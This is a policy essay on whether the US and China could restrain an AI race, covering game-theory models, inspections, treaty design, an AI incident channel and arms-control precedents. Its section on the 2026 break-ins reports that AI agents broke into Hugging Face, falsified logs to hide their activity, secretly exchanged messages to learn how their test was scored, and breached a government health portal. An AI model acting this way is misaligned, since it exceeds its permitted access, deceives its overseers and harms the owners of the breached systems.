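Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them might leave to chase a hare. Each government prefers to hold back if its rival does, but would rather race than be left behind. Both may therefore race out of fear, even though neither wants to cheat. With these payoffs, a government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 55% likely to do the same.

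The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when governments put the chance of disaster from racing above 20%. At 25%, a government would need to be 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, but at 60% it would need to be only 29% sure. A second racer might also increase the danger by making both sides hurry. If the chance of disaster were 70% with one racer and more than 90% with two, a government would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

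The Chinese and American governments both have to see the danger. If Chinese leaders put it at 40% and American leaders at 5%, China would gladly hold back alongside the United States, but it would race because it would expect the United States to do so.

### What a lead and inspections change

A government that expects to win the race has less reason to stop. If its chance of winning is 90%, racing is worth 92 points, ignoring the risk of disaster, compared with 80 for mutual restraint. It would refuse even a perfectly enforced agreement unless it put the risk of disaster above about 13%. The government that is behind would get only 28 points from the same race, so it should want an agreement whatever the risk. But if it put the risk below 20%, it would also want to cheat once the leader had stopped, and the leader would know that.

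Donald Trump's public statements fit both games. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he said at the same press conference that the problem with the technology was that "it may be too super". Fear of the technology gives him a reason to accept limits even when his country is ahead, whereas a president who believed only that the winner takes everything would have little reason to do so.

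In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections make cheating less profitable. Suppose a government caught cheating gets 57 points instead of 95 because its rival starts racing again in time. At 5% danger, a 40% chance of being caught would then be enough to deter cheating, and penalties would lower the chance needed. But if a secret run could finish before anyone noticed, even certain detection afterwards would not deter the government.

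In a stag hunt, no government gains by cheating if the other complies, so inspections mainly provide reassurance. Satellite images and chip registers could convince each government that the other has probably stopped, even if they would miss a small hidden site. The same inspections might be inadequate if both governments are confident rather than frightened, because each may then expect to gain by cheating. Inspections would make no difference to a leader who prefers the race to any agreement.

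The model leaves out a lot, including that governments can restrain themselves gradually and watch how the other side responds. This makes cooperation easier than in a single choice, but only if there will be another round, and leaders who expect one side to win decisively may doubt that there will be.

### What governments want

The US government wants to stay ahead and avoid an accident. Frudd reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and called continued American leadership the best defence. That fits poorly with the best-known break-ins of 2026, which agents built on OpenAI's models carried out. Trump says he would accept "moderate regulations" for safety, but not rules that destroy trillions of dollars of value. He faces some domestic pressure to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a Democratic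 member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But a formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

China wants access to technology and recognition as an equal. Looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In nuclear diplomacy, it refuses limits that preserve another country's lead. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way arms talks unfair while China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. By the same reasoning, China would probably reject an agreement that froze each country's stock of chips at its present level. An equal cap on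 training should appeal to it more, because the leader would reach the cap first.

The US and Chinese governments are hardly rivals on some dangers. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither country gains if terrorists can design a pathogen, so an agreement to prevent it would not have to overcome a prisoner's dilemma.

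Smaller powers have a strong interest in restraint because they can't win the race but would suffer from a disaster. Some signed the September call for stronger controls on frontier AI. But smaller powers also worry about losing access to the technology. Roytburg quotes Pakistan's warning to the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, which promises to share AI with developing countries.

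States that make chips or chipmaking equipment, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, would lose little by keeping records of what they sell, but could lose a lot if a cap reduced demand. All three are American allies, so Washington could probably persuade them to join. Taiwan is the hardest case because inspectors would need to enter TSMC's factories, yet China claims the island and most countries don't recognise it as a state. The IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear sites, which rest on a three-way arrangement with the United States, are a precedent. Taiwan's leaders might still worry that a halt would make their factories, and therefore the island's defence, matter less to Washington.

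### What an agreement could offer

Chips are the obvious inducement for China, but the United States is unwilling to sell the ones China most wants. Trump said on 20 November that only "older chips" should go to China. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent has spoken of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. The newest chips or chipmaking tools would be a better offer, but they would help China race if the agreement collapsed. The United States could reduce that risk by delivering them in instalments to declared data centres. China already bargains this way. A former Chinese foreign ministry official says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step".

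Access to American models is another possible offer, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists it among the questions the two governments have yet to settle. Providing access through an online service would be safest, because the company running it could cut off a country that broke the rules. Access would probably be worth more to countries without leading developers of their own.

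Those countries might also want a share of the benefits, such as computing time for medical research. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain. Members without nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Many of the members without weapons complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, so they are likely to want the benefits of an AI agreement early.

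Security guarantees have persuaded some countries to go without weapons. American protection is one reason West Germany, Japan and South Korea never built nuclear bombs. But in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. No third country is strong enough to protect China and the United States from each other, so a guarantee could help their allies, but the two main rivals would have to rely on inspections.

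A treaty can remove the risk of going first by taking effect only after enough states have joined. The Montreal Protocol on ozone required at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the controlled chemicals. An AI agreement could wait until states holding 90% of the world's AI chips had joined. In a stag hunt, this rule would solve much of the problem, because no state would have to hold back alone. It would help less in a prisoner's dilemma, where a state might join, wait for the others to stop, and then cheat.

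The rule also gives every essential state the power to delay. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so the treaty has never entered into force. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which ratified it only after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Miotti's draft avoids this problem by taking effect after two ratifications, but those could come from two countries with no AI industry.

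### The break-ins and the incident channel

The United States and China had begun talking again about AI before the summer's break-ins, which gave them something urgent to discuss. In July, during a test of hacking ability, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

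These incidents did not involve China, but a similar one could. If hundreds of American AI agents appeared inside a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking. The researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

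American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Brookings describes their delegations as mismatched, with the United States sending technical experts and China including political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States was more interested in managing particular risks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

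The details came during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results, with AI seventh. The two sides would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House text is almost the same, but uses "SI" and claims both leaders agreed to the term.

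Neither text defines an incident. A financier quoted in The Straits Times asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that what each side would have to tell the other is also unclear. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff to the channel.

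The Hugging Face case shows why company reporting matters. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. For a week after the attack, an American official could not have reliably told a foreign government whose agents they were. A government that had ordered an attack could also tell the other side it was an accident, so the other side would want evidence such as logs, which the agents in this case had falsified.

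A channel is also useless if one side refuses to use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could still work when tensions are high, if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange.

### From Shenzhen to Miami

Expectations for the November meeting were modest. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi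 meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account mentions no new limits on AI or response from Trump on the subject.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. They could range from shared safety tests to a cap on training. Bessent separately described an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar.

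Of these AI commitments, only the dialogue and the incident channel appear in statements that both governments have published. Trump's announcement still matters, because in September he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". But during the same trip to Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he seems to have in mind a bilateral bargain, not a worldwide regime.

The next opportunity for new commitments is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's golf resort near Miami. Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* reports that Trump and Xi are likely to meet privately, for the fourth time since May. The agenda includes new technologies, deregulation and energy security, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not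 to govern AI, so any new commitment is more likely to come from the private meeting. Trade may take up much of that meeting, since the two countries' truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### Companies that want a slower race

AI companies face much the same choice as governments. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals, so one that fears the technology has reason to want rules that bind everyone. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that.

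Amodei and Altman both addressed the UN Security Council later that month. According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's promises, and later a global alert system. Altman said that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. This is evidence that a company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, but OpenAI has given up little so far, as its pause in part of its training that summer lasted two weeks.

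The companies also have commercial reasons for their positions. Roytburg notes that only a few rich developers could easily meet the testing requirements that Amodei and Altman favour, and that both men's companies sell closed models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the council that his staff used an open Chinese model to respond to July's attack because the safeguards on closed American models had stopped them from using those. He considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger danger. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down. His chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, warned two months later against handing society over to AI.

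On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. No Chinese developer signed it. A later agreement could still use any auditors and records that result from the accord.

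### Whether rivals ever hold back

Thierer argues that a global regulator for AI would be unwise and unlikely to work. He thinks no major power will give up advanced capabilities while its adversaries pursue them, openly or in secret. He accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, but warns that reducing one danger can increase another, such as war. He would prefer that many bodies, including professional associations and other non-governmental groups, develop norms and keep countries talking. He also argues that the United States should make sure it has whatever capabilities its adversaries have.

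Many specialists expect only limited cooperation in the near future. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely". A Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends cooperating in narrow areas of shared risk, for example through exchanges on safety testing and exercises for AI emergencies. Networks of experts can start this work before every government agrees. But they can't inspect a secret data centre or punish its owner, so they are of little use against a state that has decided to cheat.

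Thierer's argument is strongest in a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring. Under the draft treaties, however, members would stop together and check each other's compliance, so no country would have to stop alone and hope that the rest followed. If both governments in the model took his advice to match every adversary's capabilities, they would also end up with an outcome that each likes less than mutual restraint.

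Rivals have in fact limited important weapons, but the details matter.

| Agreement | What the rivals limited | Could each detect cheating? | Likely gain from cheating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accident and naval agreements, 1971–72 | No weapons; they agreed to give warnings and follow rules at sea | Usually | Small | The naval agreement outlasted the Cold War |
| US-Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers and missile defences | Mostly, by satellite | Small | Limits largely held; the US left the defence treaty in 2002 |
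| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No | Uncertain | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| US-Soviet missile treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Yes, with inspectors | Small | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Proposed cap on AI training | The most capable new models | Partly | Possibly decisive | Not agreed |

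The 1971 US-Soviet agreement is the closest precedent for the incident channel. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and neither had to give up anything. The match is imperfect because an AI incident is harder to define than a nuclear explosion, and private companies run most AI agents, whereas governments owned the missiles.

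A cap on AI training resembles the missile agreements much less. By 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so a few hundred extra missiles would not have won a war. Leaders who think the first state to build superintelligence will dominate the rest would expect to gain far more from cheating. Missiles also had no commercial market, while AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year. The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying comparison, because the Soviet Union accepted a complete ban that nobody could verify and then violated it. An AI cap would at least be monitored through inspections, chip records and satellite images.

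None of these cases is a good precedent for losing control of AI. A secret stock of missiles threatens mainly the other side, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would also threaten the country that built it. If both governments came to believe that, they would have a stronger reason to keep their promises than the superpowers had in 1972.

A shared scare can lead rival states to take the first steps toward arms control quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests two months later. They did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.
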